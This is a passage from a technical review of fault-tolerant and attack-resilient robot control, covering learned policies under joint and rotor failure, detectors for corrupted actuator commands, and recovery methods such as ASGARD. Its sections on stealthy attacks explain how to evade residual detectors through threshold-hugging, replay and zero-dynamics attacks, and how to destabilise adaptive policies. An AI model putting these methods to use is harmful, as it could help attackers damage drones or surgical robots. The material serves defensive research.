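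Adding more faults would require many more simulated robots, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. The four conditions required more than 16,000 simulated robots, about 4,096 for each. One or two of twelve joints can fail in 78 ways. At the same rate, covering all of them and the healthy condition would take more than 320,000 robots.

*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* explores building the quadruped's mechanical structure into the policy's network instead of adding a way to identify the fault.

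### Estimating the strength left in each joint

A worn joint may still be useful, but a fixed list of failures classes every joint as either working or failed. Zhang, Wang and Zuo therefore give each joint a health value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the joint's command as the effectiveness λ does.

A network called HealthNet estimates these values from the last ten observations and commands. During training, the simulator supplies the true values and the network learns to reduce its squared error. The policy receives the estimates along with its usual observations, so it can rely less on a weak joint while still using it.

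Damaged joints in the tests kept 70%, 50%, 30% or none of their commanded action. The level normally stayed fixed for a whole episode, so the tests varied the severity of the damage but generally did not make it worsen over time. All tests were in simulation and covered up to three faulty joints on a two-legged walker, up to eight of twelve on both a Go2 and the two-legged robot Cassie, and up to four of seven on a Panda robot arm.

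The table gives average return for the walking robots and the share of tasks completed for the arm, all with faulty joints.

| Robot and task | Trained without faults | Trained with faults, no health estimate | Trained with faults and a health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
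| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda, opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Panda, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Training with faults helped little on most tasks unless the policy also received the health estimate. But a tolerant policy on the drone did well at losses of up to 45%. The drone had only one weak rotor at a time, while these robots could have many combinations of faulty joints, which probably makes it harder for one behaviour to work for all of them.

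Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested which information mattered by replacing the separate estimates with one number for the robot's overall health. Performance fell to 82% of the full method's with this single number and to 75% without any health input. An estimate of overall damage therefore improves performance, but identifying which joints are weak improves it more.

The largest reported gain is 928%, on Cassie with six to eight faulty joints. The percentage is so high mainly because the policy trained without faults scored only 3.94, compared with 40.50 for the full method. The full method beat that policy in 94% of the conditions tested on the Go2, 84% on Cassie and 82% on the arm.

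In these tests, a disabled joint on the Go2 or Cassie behaves more like a locked joint than like Kyon's unpowered knee, which produces no torque and swings freely. The health value scales how far the target angle moves from a default pose, so at a health of 0 the PD loop still holds the joint at its default angle with full strength. The HealthNet results therefore do not show whether a Go2 could walk with a limp leg.

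### Why a drone that loses a rotor may have to spin

A quadrotor's four thrusts, T1 to T4, control four things: its total lift and its torques in pitch, roll and yaw, which is rotation about the vertical axis. Suppose rotors 1 and 3 are at the front and back and rotors 2 and 4 are at the left and right. Rotors 1 and 3 turn in one direction and rotors 2 and 4 in the other, and each one twists the body against its own rotation. If l is the length of each arm and c is a constant, the torques are:

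pitch = l(T1 − T3)

roll = l(T2 − T4)

yaw = c(T1 + T3 − T2 − T4)

If rotor 1 stops, T1 is 0, and the pitch torque is zero only if T3 is also 0. Rotors 2 and 4 then have to carry the whole weight, W, so each produces twice its normal hovering thrust. Their yaw torques add up to −cW, and rotor 3 can't cancel them without tipping the drone over. The drone spins faster until air resistance balances this torque.

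The controller gives up control of the heading to keep control of the tilt. Tilt determines where the thrust points, so the drone can still hold its height and fly to a chosen place. This requires a maximum thrust, with all rotors working, of at least twice the drone's weight, and somewhat more in practice to leave room for corrections.

A partly weakened rotor may not force the drone to spin. Zhou, Cao and colleagues flew a drone that could produce thrust of 3.5 times its weight, or about 0.88 times its weight per rotor. A rotor that loses 70% of its thrust can still produce about 0.26 times the drone's weight, just above the quarter it needs to supply in a level hover.

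Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, flew a real 1.15 kg drone after complete rotor failures. In one test, they jammed a motor with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at one metre. The onboard system detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped to 0.45 metres and then climbed back, spinning at 11 radians per second (about 1.75 turns per second).

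With a propeller removed, the drone also flew through a cluttered room while a person moved the obstacles. In a forest, again with a failed rotor, it passed through a gap less than a metre wide. Small plates on the landing gear slowed its spin, and a laser scanner with a 360-degree view let it map its surroundings as it turned.

This controller uses a physical model of the drone, not a learned policy, to calculate commands 200 times a second. After diagnosing a failed rotor, it sets that rotor's available thrust to zero. Faster diagnosis can improve recovery. In simulated flights along a figure-eight path, the drone recovered from 90% of propeller failures and all motor failures, compared with 60% and 70% with a slower detection method. Each group had 20 flights, so the difference for propeller failures is only six flights. When the drone was hovering, it recovered every time with either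 method.

A controller can also handle a failure without any information about the fault. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) treats the missing thrust as a disturbance and estimates its effect. In outdoor tests, this method kept a quadrotor flying with one, two or three failed rotors. However, a drone using this controller crashed when Zhou, Wang and colleagues simulated failures during takeoff, which leaves little height in which to recover.

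The evidence for learned policies after complete rotor loss is weaker. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (Habib, Maqsood and ud Din, 2025) trains a controller to hold a drone's height on three propellers, but only in simulation. It puts no constraints on the drone's orientation angles or horizontal position, and aims to keep it hovering long enough to save the hardware and payload. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) proves that a conventional controller can keep a drone with one failed rotor on a set path under certain assumptions, but also tests this only in simulation.

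### Wrong diagnoses and unfamiliar faults

A policy that adapts to a fault can do harm if it has identified the wrong one. In the worked system, a policy that estimates the motor's strength as λ_est commands −1.2x/λ_est, which gives

x' = 1.2(1 − λ/λ_est)x

The deviation shrinks as long as the estimate of the motor's strength is between about 0.55 and 6 times the true value. If the estimate is too high, the policy responds too weakly but usually still recovers. If it is much too low, the policy overreacts and the deviation grows. Overestimating a motor's strength is therefore safer than underestimating it in this system, although this may not hold for a robot with many joints.

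With separate experts, a wrong diagnosis can change the robot's whole behaviour. If the detector wrongly reported two failed hind legs, a healthy robot could drop to the ground and start dragging itself. Turrisi and colleagues do not report how accurate their detector is or what happens when it selects the wrong expert. Giving the robot wrong diagnoses in simulation would be a simple way to test the effect of a wrong selection.

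Several faults at once are harder to handle than one because the healthy parts may already be doing extra work. A robot on three legs has few ways to respond if another leg fails. Kyon's policy was trained with one faulty joint at a time, and the only two-leg failure the Go2 experts were trained for involved both hind legs. HealthNet covered the widest range of combinations, but its faulty joints all had the same kind of fault.

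None of these studies shows that a policy can handle a kind of fault absent from its training. The drone trained on thrust losses of up to 50% coped with a 60% loss, but this was a more severe version of a fault it had trained on. HealthNet's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot represent a motor that responds too strongly or adds a constant bias. Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave locked joints, delays and damage that worsens over time to future work.

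A new task can be as difficult for a fault-tolerant policy as a new fault. *FT-WBC* argues that fault-tolerant walking methods do not transfer easily to a legged robot with an arm. The arm shifts the robot's balance, and the body has to lean to extend the arm's reach, so a weak leg can spoil the manipulation even if the robot can still walk.

### What could an adversary add?

Zhang, Wang and Zuo mention earlier work that trained policies on damage chosen by an adversary. But in the 2026 studies of walking robots, the faults are random or come from a fixed set, and they usually last until the end of an episode. That gives the policy time to identify the fault and change how it moves. An attacker could keep changing the fault so that the policy's estimate of it is always out of date.

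In the worked system, this can make adaptation a weakness. Suppose the policy estimates λ from the previous step, and an attacker alternates λ between 0.4 and 1. When the estimate is 0.4 but the motor is back at full strength, the policy overcorrects and x is multiplied by −1.8. At the next step, the estimate is 1 but the motor delivers only 40%, so x is multiplied by 0.72. Each pair of steps makes the deviation about 30% larger, so it keeps growing. A policy that always assumed a healthy motor would return x to zero at the first full-strength step.

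A system that uses ten steps of history, as HealthNet does, would react more slowly, but an attacker could slow the switching to match. After one leg loses power, the robot shifts its weight to the other three, and an attacker could also exploit this new gait by restoring that leg and disabling another. The robot would then be relying on the newly disabled leg while its policy was still compensating for the first fault.

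An attacker could briefly alter the commands to two healthy legs so that the robot's movements resemble a known failure, which could cause a detector to select the wrong expert. To test for these weaknesses, researchers could train an adversary to choose which joints to weaken, when to start and when to switch, and then count how often the robot falls.

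## How can a corrupted command be detected?

The diagnosis networks in the previous section learn to identify particular faults, but an altered command may match none of them. A more general detector can compare the signal that reaches the motor with the one the controller sent, or the robot's movement with the movement the commanded action should have produced.

### Reading back the signal

A controller could measure the signal at the motor and compare it with its own output. But interference can change the signal millions of times a second, faster than a small microcontroller can sample it. Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems*, therefore make the comparison with an analogue circuit:

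1. The controller sends out two identical copies of the signal, one on the wire to the motor's electronics and one on a reference wire.
2. A differential amplifier subtracts one copy from the other and magnifies the difference.
3. A comparator, which checks a voltage against a threshold, alerts the controller if the difference is too large.

The attacker's signal reaches both wires, so the method works only if one wire picks it up more strongly. If the main wire picks up K times as much as the reference wire, the share left after subtraction is (K − 1)/K. The interference cancels out when K is 1, and 90% of it remains when K is 10. A loop added to the main wire and a short reference wire made K large.

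In tests on a motor driver, the circuit detected all 210 wireless attacks, which shortened the pulses that set the motor's speed. On an audio amplifier, it detected all 240 signals injected through a wire and 389 of 400 sent from an antenna. The 11 it missed were weak, high-frequency signals that barely affected the amplifier, and the circuit raised no false alarms.

These were bench tests, with a signal generator in place of the controller and no motor attached. The antenna was about two centimetres from the wire. The researchers tested only the low-power wire leading to the driver, because they estimate that attacking the wire between driver and motor would take about 45 times as much power.

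They also give a proof that a designer can detect any attack above a chosen power without false alarms from noise. The proof assumes the same noise level with and without an attack. In practice, the threshold has to exceed the highest normal noise level, so a weak attack could stay below it when noise is low. Zhang and Rasmussen suggest adjusting the threshold as the noise changes.

The circuit can raise an alarm before the motor has moved, but it detects only corruption on the wire between the two points it compares. The two copies of the command still match if malicious software changes the command before the controller makes them, or if a propeller breaks.

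### Predicting the next movement

To catch those cases, a detector can use a model of the robot to predict its next state from the commanded action. The residual, e, is the measured state minus the prediction. In the worked system x' = 1.2x + u, where the policy commands u = −0.7x,

e = x' − (1.2x + u)

With a healthy motor and exact measurements, e is zero. If a bias of 0.1 enters after the policy, e is 0.1 from the first step, well before the deviation reaches its lasting value of 0.2. The prediction must use the original command, because a detector that received the altered command would predict the altered movement and detect no fault.

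Noise makes real residuals fluctuate. In this example, random disturbances give e a standard deviation of 0.05, and under the bias it varies around an average of 0.1.

The chi-squared test judges one step at a time. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define its statistic as

q = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where e may contain several measurements and the matrix Σ describes their normal variation. With a single measurement, q is the square of e divided by its standard deviation. On a healthy system with normally distributed noise, q follows a chi-squared distribution and its average equals the number of measurements. The detector raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold.

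An alarm threshold of 9 corresponds to a residual of three standard deviations. Noise alone exceeds it on 0.27% of steps, which at 50 steps a second means a false alarm about every seven seconds. Raising the threshold to 22 reduces false alarms to one every two hours. But the bias of 0.1 then takes about 280 steps, or nearly six seconds, to raise an alarm, because it crosses the threshold only when combined with unusually large noise.

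### Adding up small residuals

A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) finds small, persistent errors sooner because it remembers earlier residuals:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

At each step, the test subtracts an allowance k from the residual before adding it to S, and it raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. With k at 0.05 and h at 0.3, a bias of 0.1 adds 0.05 to S per step on average, so the alarm comes after about six steps. A second sum, using −e, detects biases in the other direction. With the noise assumed above, the two sums give a false alarm roughly every two hours, about as often as the stricter chi-squared test, but detect the bias about forty times faster.

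Murguia and Ruths add up q instead of e, so one sum covers many sensors and every direction. The allowance must be larger than the average of q on a healthy system, or the sum will climb to the threshold even without a fault.

A bias smaller than the allowance can go undetected. With little noise, a constant bias just under 0.05 never makes the sum grow, yet it holds the system almost 0.1 from its target because the memoryless policy cannot remove the offset. Noise makes such a bias easier to detect, since a run of residuals in the same direction eventually pushes the sum over the threshold. With the noise assumed here, that takes about one second for a bias just under 0.05 and two and a half minutes for a bias of 0.02.

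Lowering the allowance would catch smaller biases but cause more false alarms, unless the designer also raised the threshold, which would delay every alarm. An inaccurate model creates the same tradeoff. On a walking robot, a foot that lands slightly early may produce a larger residual than a moderately weak motor.

### Checking a surgical robot's commands before they run

A detector can also predict what a command will do and stop it before it takes effect. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) built such a check for RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a console. They wanted to stop any command that would make the instrument jump by more than one millimetre within one or two milliseconds.

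The robot's software sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. For each command, the detector simulates the three joints that contribute most to the instrument's position, which takes about 0.011 milliseconds. It raises an alarm only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all exceed their thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles of values from 600 fault-free runs of the model.

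Researchers compared the detector with the robot's existing safety checks in 3,286 simulated runs. In some runs they altered the torque commands after those checks, and in others they altered the surgeon's inputs as the software received them.

| What the attack altered | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque commands | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Torque commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |
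| Surgeon's inputs | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |

The model detected more attacks and detected them before the arm moved, but it also raised more false alarms. All the runs simulated attacks, so a false alarm was probably an alarm about a change too small to cause a jump. If so, the figures do not measure how often the detector would interrupt normal operation.

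The detector must check commands at a point after which the attacker cannot alter them. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the detector in the hardware just before the motor controllers. The small processor there might be too slow to run the model, so they suggest adding a separate trusted chip.

### How small a deviation can a detector find?

A detector for sudden jumps can miss a slow push in the wrong direction. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues measured the smallest deviation that several detectors could find on the RAVEN II robot in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026). They added synthetic attacks to recordings from real hardware and compared the results with a clinical tolerance of one millimetre.

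One test used the tracking error, the gap between the joint position the software requests and the position it measures. The test detected false torques once they had moved the instrument by 0.53 millimetres, but false target positions only at 2.85 millimetres. A false torque drives the arm away from its target, so the error builds up. With a false target, the servo moves the arm to the wrong place and the error soon fades. A more accurate servo therefore makes false targets harder to detect, unless the detector has a copy of the original target.

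The researchers also trained a neural network on 227-millisecond windows of data. They counted a deviation as detectable if an altered window scored higher than a normal one at least 90% of the time. The table compares attacks on the command stream with attacks on the reported joint positions.

| Pattern of the change | Commands | Reported positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 0.29 mm | 0.14 mm |
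| Steady drift | Not detected | 1.30 mm |
| Random noise | Not detected | 0.031 mm |

A drift in the command stream resembles a surgeon adjusting position, and added noise resembles a hand tremor. A learned policy's commands have neither feature, so the sizes of drift and noise that can be detected in them could be quite different.

Running an alarm is also much harder than ranking windows correctly 90% of the time. The detector makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. When Zhang, Afroze and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate, the network could not reliably detect any of the three patterns in the reported positions, however large the patterns were. This was because a few normal windows scored so high that the threshold had to be set above almost all the other scores.

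### A learned detector for drones

A learned detector can check whether motor signals are consistent with other flight measurements, without an explicit physical model. *ConFIDe* (Asif, Mohammad and colleagues, 2024) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. The inputs are 33 flight-control measurements and the signals to the drone's four motors. Because the network was trained only on normal flights, it should reconstruct unusual combinations of these inputs poorly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

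In the main test, the researchers altered a quarter of the recorded samples by inverting the pulse lengths that set motor speed. Their published scores imply that the detector flagged about 7.6% of normal samples. At 50 samples a second, that would mean nearly four false alarms every second, so a usable system would have to combine many samples before reacting. The detector caught about 93% of the altered samples when the attack changed all four motors, but only 36% when it changed motors 1 and 2.

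In a simulated attack that changed the drone's firmware, the detector caught 30 of 31 altered samples and raised no false alarms on 94 normal ones. On real hardware, it classified all 20 altered and all 10 normal samples correctly. But ten normal samples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in four. The drone was also in a laboratory with its propellers removed, and vibration and wind in a real flight would make the normal data more varied.

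The network takes about 2.6 milliseconds to process each sample on a laptop. The total delay also includes the time it takes to collect the data and for an attack to become noticeable.

The drone in these tests used a conventional flight controller. A learned policy may react to a disturbance with commands that never occurred in the detector's training data, which could cause false alarms while the drone is recovering normally.

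### Why different causes look alike

An alarm shows that the robot isn't moving as predicted, but often not why. In the worked system, four different causes eventually produce exactly the same data:

| Cause | Measured deviation | Residual | True deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor bias of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steady wind that adds 0.1 per step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Off-centre load that adds 0.1 per step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
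| Sensor that reads 0.5 too low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The wind, the load and the motor all push the system in the same way. The sensor fault causes the policy to hold the system at 0.7 while the reading is 0.2. A sudden sensor fault might be detectable at its onset, because it causes one large residual of −0.5 before the smaller ones. If the sensor drifts slowly, there is no such jump.

Payload and wear could similarly be confused with an attack on the surgical robot. Over six hours with a 500-gram load and no attack, the reported angle of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from the reading of a more accurate external sensor. In a 227-millisecond window, the drift was about eight millionths of a degree, far below the normal variation. A test repeated about once an hour could reveal such changes by comparing the external sensor with two motors that share a cable. But removing the load shifted the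 test's calibration by 0.12 degrees, so a new payload could look like tampering.

The cause of an unexpected movement is easier to identify in a robot with several motors because each cause affects a different combination of movements. If a quadrotor's front rotor loses thrust, the drone loses lift, tips forwards and experiences a yaw torque. A weight hanging from the front arm also reduces net lift and tips the drone forwards, without producing a yaw torque. But the yaw effect may be small, and a gust can briefly produce almost any combination of movements.

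### Extra sensors and test signals

An independent measurement can distinguish causes that otherwise look the same. A second position sensor would reveal the position-sensor fault listed in the table, and an airspeed sensor could reveal wind. A motor-speed sensor can reveal a motor that does not follow its command, but not a lost propeller.

A second communication channel can help locate tampering between the controller and the robot. *Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks* proposes two channels in each direction between a pair of remotely operated robots. An observer on each side compares the real robot's position with a model's, and the system uses the observer's output to select a channel.

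A small test signal can expose a weak motor that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the motor in the worked system has fallen to 60% effectiveness, which has no effect while the system is at rest. If the controller adds a random sequence of +0.05 and −0.05 to its commands, a healthy motor delivers 0.05 and the weak one only 0.03. This difference is smaller than the noise in any one step, but averaging over about 57 steps, just over a second, reduces the uncertainty to a third of the difference.

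A constant bias or steady wind does not change the response to the test signal, so the test can distinguish either from a weak motor, but not from each other. A heavier payload makes a drone respond less to all its motors, whereas a weak rotor reduces the response to only one, so testing each motor separately can tell them apart.

A controller can check for corrupted commands by deliberately disturbing its own robot. Zhang and Rasmussen describe earlier work by Muniraj and Farhood that made small disturbances to a drone's actuators at random times and checked for them in the sensor readings. Zhang and Rasmussen criticise this method for giving up some stability in return for security. It also detects an attack only after the actuator has started to misbehave.

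### Attacks that leave little or no residual

An attacker who knows the detector can stay just below its threshold. Murguia and Ruths study zero-alarm attacks on sensor readings, which do as much damage as possible without raising an alarm. An attacker who alters commands can try the same strategy. In the worked system, false commands that held the residual exactly at the chi-squared threshold of 22 would keep the system about 0.47 from its target. With the cumulative sum, the lasting deviation could not exceed 0.1, because a larger residual would eventually push the sum past its threshold.

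These figures are upper limits because an attacker who changes only the command must act before that step's noise is known, and so must leave a margin or risk an alarm. An attacker who alters sensor readings can see each true reading before choosing a false one. A sensor error can also hide a much larger deviation while producing the same residual, as the table of causes showed.

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while sending harmful commands to the motors, as Stuxnet did with its valve attack. This leaves no unusual residual under two conditions:

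- The attacker replaces every reading that the detector uses.
- The recording fits what the robot is supposed to be doing, so that the policy's commands agree with the replayed readings.

The second condition is easy to meet when a machine runs at constant speed. On a walking robot, the recording would also have to match the requested direction and the current phase of the gait.

A secret random test signal, often called a watermark, can expose a replay. The replayed readings contain the response to an old test signal, which does not match the current one. If the test signal in the worked system has the same standard deviation as the noise, a replay triples the variance of the residual and raises the average of q from 1 to 3. A sensor that the attacker cannot reach is a simpler defence, if one is available.

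A more capable attacker can alter the live readings instead of replaying old ones. The attacker adds δ to the command, calculates how this will move the robot, and subtracts the effect of that movement from every reading. If the attacker has access to all the readings and a perfect model of the robot, the residual does not change. A watermark does not help because the readings still contain the correct response to it. Any error in the attacker's model changes the residual, and the change grows with the hidden movement.

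However, the attacker may not need much accuracy. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues showed that an attacker could defeat their slower test, which checks whether two measurements change together, by altering both in the right proportion. The attacker's estimate of that proportion only had to be within 10% of the true value, and the attacker could get such an estimate from public data.

Some attacks can evade detection without access to the sensors. Suppose two motors lift the ends of a platform and the only sensor measures the height of its centre. If an attack raises one end by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the platform tilts but the measured height stays the same.

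A zero-dynamics attack uses the same idea over time. The attacker chooses each disturbance to cancel, in every sensor, the effect of the hidden movement that earlier disturbances have caused. For a linear model with state s, disturbance δ and sensor readings y,

s' = Fs + Gδ and y = Cs

such an attack exists if there is a number μ, a state v other than zero and a disturbance d for which

Fv + Gd = μv and Cv = 0

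The disturbance is d at the first step and is multiplied by μ at each later step. The state moves with it in the direction v, which the sensors cannot measure. If μ is between −1 and 1, this hidden movement fades. If μ is above 1 or below −1, the movement grows until something breaks or a motor reaches its limit.

For example, let p be a measured position, w a hidden movement and δ the attacker's disturbance, with p' = 0.5p + w + δ and w' = 0.5w − 0.7δ. Choosing δ = −w keeps p at zero while w grows by 20% per step. An attacker can start from rest with a disturbance of −0.001 and increase its size by 20% each step. The measured position never moves by more than about 0.001, but the hidden movement passes 1 after 38 steps. If the motor cannot deliver more than 1, the disturbance can then no longer cancel w, and a residual appears, possibly too late.

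The most direct defence is to measure the hidden movement, for instance with a tilt sensor on the platform. Designers can check the condition above for each proposed set of sensors, at least near a steady posture where a linear model is accurate. A legged robot's model changes whenever a foot lands or lifts off, so the attacker would have to change the cancelling disturbance at the same moment.

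## How can a system recover from a corrupted command?

A system can respond to a corrupted command by restoring the command the policy intended, compensating for the error with a different command, switching to a simpler trusted controller, or stopping. Detecting the corruption does not by itself put a robot back on course, and some attacks go undetected.

| Response | What it needs to know | When it must act |
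|---|---|---|
| Restore the command | The original command, or a good estimate of it | Before the motor executes the altered one |
| Compensate | The size and direction of the error, or its effect on the robot's movement | While the working actuators still have force to spare |
| Switch to a backup | That something is wrong, and which route to the motors is still sound | Before the robot reaches a state the backup cannot recover from |
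| Stop | That something is wrong, and where it is safe to stop | Early enough to finish stopping before anything breaks |

In the worked system, x' = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −0.7x, an uncorrected bias of 0.1 leaves a lasting deviation of 0.2. If a component beside the motor restores every command, the deviation stays at zero. Compensation starts a step late, because a sensor can't detect the bias until it has moved the system. By then the deviation is 0.1. The controller then subtracts 0.1 from each command, and the deviation halves at every step.

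A backup controller has to take over before the deviation grows too large to correct. Suppose an attacker makes the motor execute the largest allowed command, 1, at every step. Starting from zero, the deviation grows to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and then 5.37. No allowed command can bring the system back from beyond 5, so the backup has to take over within three steps, or 60 milliseconds at 50 Hz. Switching the motor off would not help, because the deviation grows by 20% per step even without a command. A drone has the same problem, but a robot arm with brakes can stop.

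On a real robot, the time available to recover depends on the size of the error. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that small false torques had no effect on their surgical robot unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because its ordinary controller corrected them in every one-millisecond cycle. Larger false torques could make the arm jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds.

### Compensating without waiting for an alarm

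A system that compensates all the time does not need a detector. *Learn-to-Recover* (Fei, Tu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a drone's conventional stabiliser, the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, and runs a learned policy beside it. The policy receives 22 numbers that describe the drone's orientation, position error, movement and current motor commands. It returns a small correction for each of the four motors, which the drone adds to ArduPilot's commands.

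The policy trained in simulated flights of up to five seconds. A quarter of the flights had no attack. In the rest, the simulator chose an attack at random at the start and kept it unchanged to the end. Motor attacks replaced one motor's signal with a constant between 70% and 80% of full throttle, and other attacks replaced sensor readings. The reward fell with position error, instability, and the size of the policy's corrections. The last penalty taught the policy to interfere little in normal flight.

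Fei and colleagues compared this policy with two conventional methods. One diagnoses the fault and then reconfigures the controller. The other, a robust controller, treats the altered thrust as a disturbance and adapts to it. The table gives the root-mean-square sideways error in millimetres, averaged over five simulated ten-second flights.

| Attack on one motor | Diagnosis | Robust controller | Learned correction |
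|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fixed at 72% | 107 | 15 | 26 |
| Signal fixed at 75% | 1,034 | 83 | 20 |
| Signal fixed at 80% | 4,160 | 1,049 | 13 |
| Signal raised by a constant 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| Signal multiplied by 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 71 |
| Slowly changing replacement | 1,649 | 88 | 23 |
| Slowly changing bias | 15 | 65 | 34 |
| Slowly changing multiplier | 31 | 81 | 40 |

The learned correction did much better than the other methods when the attack replaced the signal with a value far from normal, which was also the kind of attack it had trained on. The robust controller had the smallest error in all six tests with a constant bias or multiplier, and the diagnostic method had the smallest error in all four tests where the bias or multiplier changed over time. The learned correction's main advantage is therefore consistency, since its error was at most 72 millimetres in every motor test.

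The researchers fixed one motor on a real drone at 73% for five seconds. The drone held its sideways position but lost height and could not control its heading. They tested only mild attacks on hardware to avoid damage, and 73% is close to the 71% this drone needs to hover.

The drone loses its heading because the yaw torques from its two pairs of opposite motors no longer cancel. If these percentages are shares of maximum thrust and one motor sticks at 80%, the opposite motor must also produce 80% to keep the drone from tipping. The other two must then drop to 62% to keep the total lift unchanged.

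Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, applied the same idea to a car-like robot. The speed and steering angle that the robot executes are each the sum of a conventional controller's output, the attacker's false data and a learned correction. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to push the robot off its path with as little false data as possible, then trained the correction against that attacker.

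The correction also worked in simulation against random attacks and attacks that depended on the car's state. The researchers then ran the trained networks on a real car without further training, and it followed a circle and a figure of eight under attack with a small tracking error. They present these results as plotted paths, without success rates. They also chose one correction policy from ten they had trained, so the plots do not show how reliably training succeeds.

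### When the actuators run out of range

Compensation fails when the correction requires more than the actuators can deliver. If a motor executes 60% of each command, a controller can obtain 0.5 by sending a command of 0.83. To obtain 0.8, it would have to send 1.33, which is impossible if commands are limited to 1. The motor then delivers at most 0.6, even if the controller's estimate of the fault is accurate.

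The drone in the *Learn-to-Recover* experiments had little spare thrust. Hovering took 71% of each motor's maximum thrust, or 284% of one motor's maximum across all four. If one motor died, the opposite one would also have to stop, as in the rotor failures described earlier, and the remaining two could supply only 200%, so Fei and colleagues did not test total motor failure. A weakened motor must still produce at least 42% of its original maximum thrust, because that motor and its opposite at 42% and the other two at 100% add up to 284%. At that point the two strong motors have no thrust left for steering or resisting wind.

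An attack can use up this reserve even when every motor works. If commands range from −1 to 1 and an attacker adds 0.8 to the controller's output, the lowest command the controller can get to the motor is −0.2. A component after the attacker can still send −1 because it can replace the altered command.

Recovery may also depend on an actuator that the attacker controls. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) models a machine in which pneumatic cylinders push coloured parts into buffers. If an attacker can trigger only one of two cylinders, the machine can use the other to return to a safe condition. If both are vulnerable, no strategy can guarantee recovery, because the only way back from some positions uses a vulnerable cylinder.

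### How ASGARD restores a command

ASGARD, which Salehi and Pattabiraman published in September 2026, places a network called the monitor between the policy and the actuators. It is meant for the memory attack described at the start. Each control step runs as follows:

1. An encoder takes the last 80 steps of the drone's position, orientation and velocities, together with its past commands. It compresses them into 15 numbers that are meant to describe the drone's condition and any attack in progress.
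2. The policy turns those 15 numbers into a command for pitch, roll, thrust and gain.
3. A further output predicts the state the drone should reach next if it executes that command correctly.
4. The command waits in writable memory, where an attacker may change it.
5. The monitor receives the 15 numbers, the command as it now stands and the predicted state. It outputs a corrected command, which goes to the actuators.

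If l stands for the 15 numbers, ã for the command that the monitor receives and ŝ for the predicted next state, the executed command is

a' = M(l, ã, ŝ)

The monitor M runs at every step, without a separate detection stage, and should return the command unchanged when there is no attack.

Training uses the teacher-student method. The teacher's privileged information includes which command the attacker is altering, by how much and for how long. The teacher's monitor trains on both altered and unaltered commands to

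minimise E[ ‖M(l, ã, ŝ) − a‖² ]

where a is the command that the policy originally produced. The simulated drone executes the monitor's output during this training, so a poor correction affects the rest of the flight. The prediction of the next state learns only from what would have happened under the unaltered command.

The student then reuses the teacher's policy unchanged. The student's encoder learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the drone's history alone, and to make the policy output the same commands. The student's monitor learns to match the teacher's corrections under identical attacks.

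### What ASGARD achieved in simulation

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested the system on a simulated quadcopter that flew to randomly chosen waypoints. They compared it with plain reinforcement learning and with *ARMOR* (2025), a learned drone controller designed to withstand false sensor readings. ARMOR also compresses the drone's state into a short description, but sends its commands to the actuators without checking them. The table gives the share of missions completed, then the share that ended in a crash.

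| Altered command | Largest bias | Longest attack | Plain reinforcement learning | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | ±4 | 90 s | 18%, 69% | 25%, 57% | 95%, 0% |
| Roll | ±1 | 90 s | 19%, 80% | 23%, 75% | 94%, 0% |
| Thrust | ±5 | 120 s | 61%, 3% | 68%, 0% | 97%, 0% |
| Gain | ±15 | 150 s | 64%, 35% | 85%, 14% | 94%, 0% |
| All four | ±1 | 60 s | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 67%, 10% |

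Across the four attacks on a single command, ASGARD completed 95% of missions on average, compared with about 50% for ARMOR and 40% for plain reinforcement learning. When the attack altered all four commands, ASGARD completed 67% and the other two completed none. Most of ASGARD's incomplete missions in that test did not end in a crash, so they presumably ran out of time.

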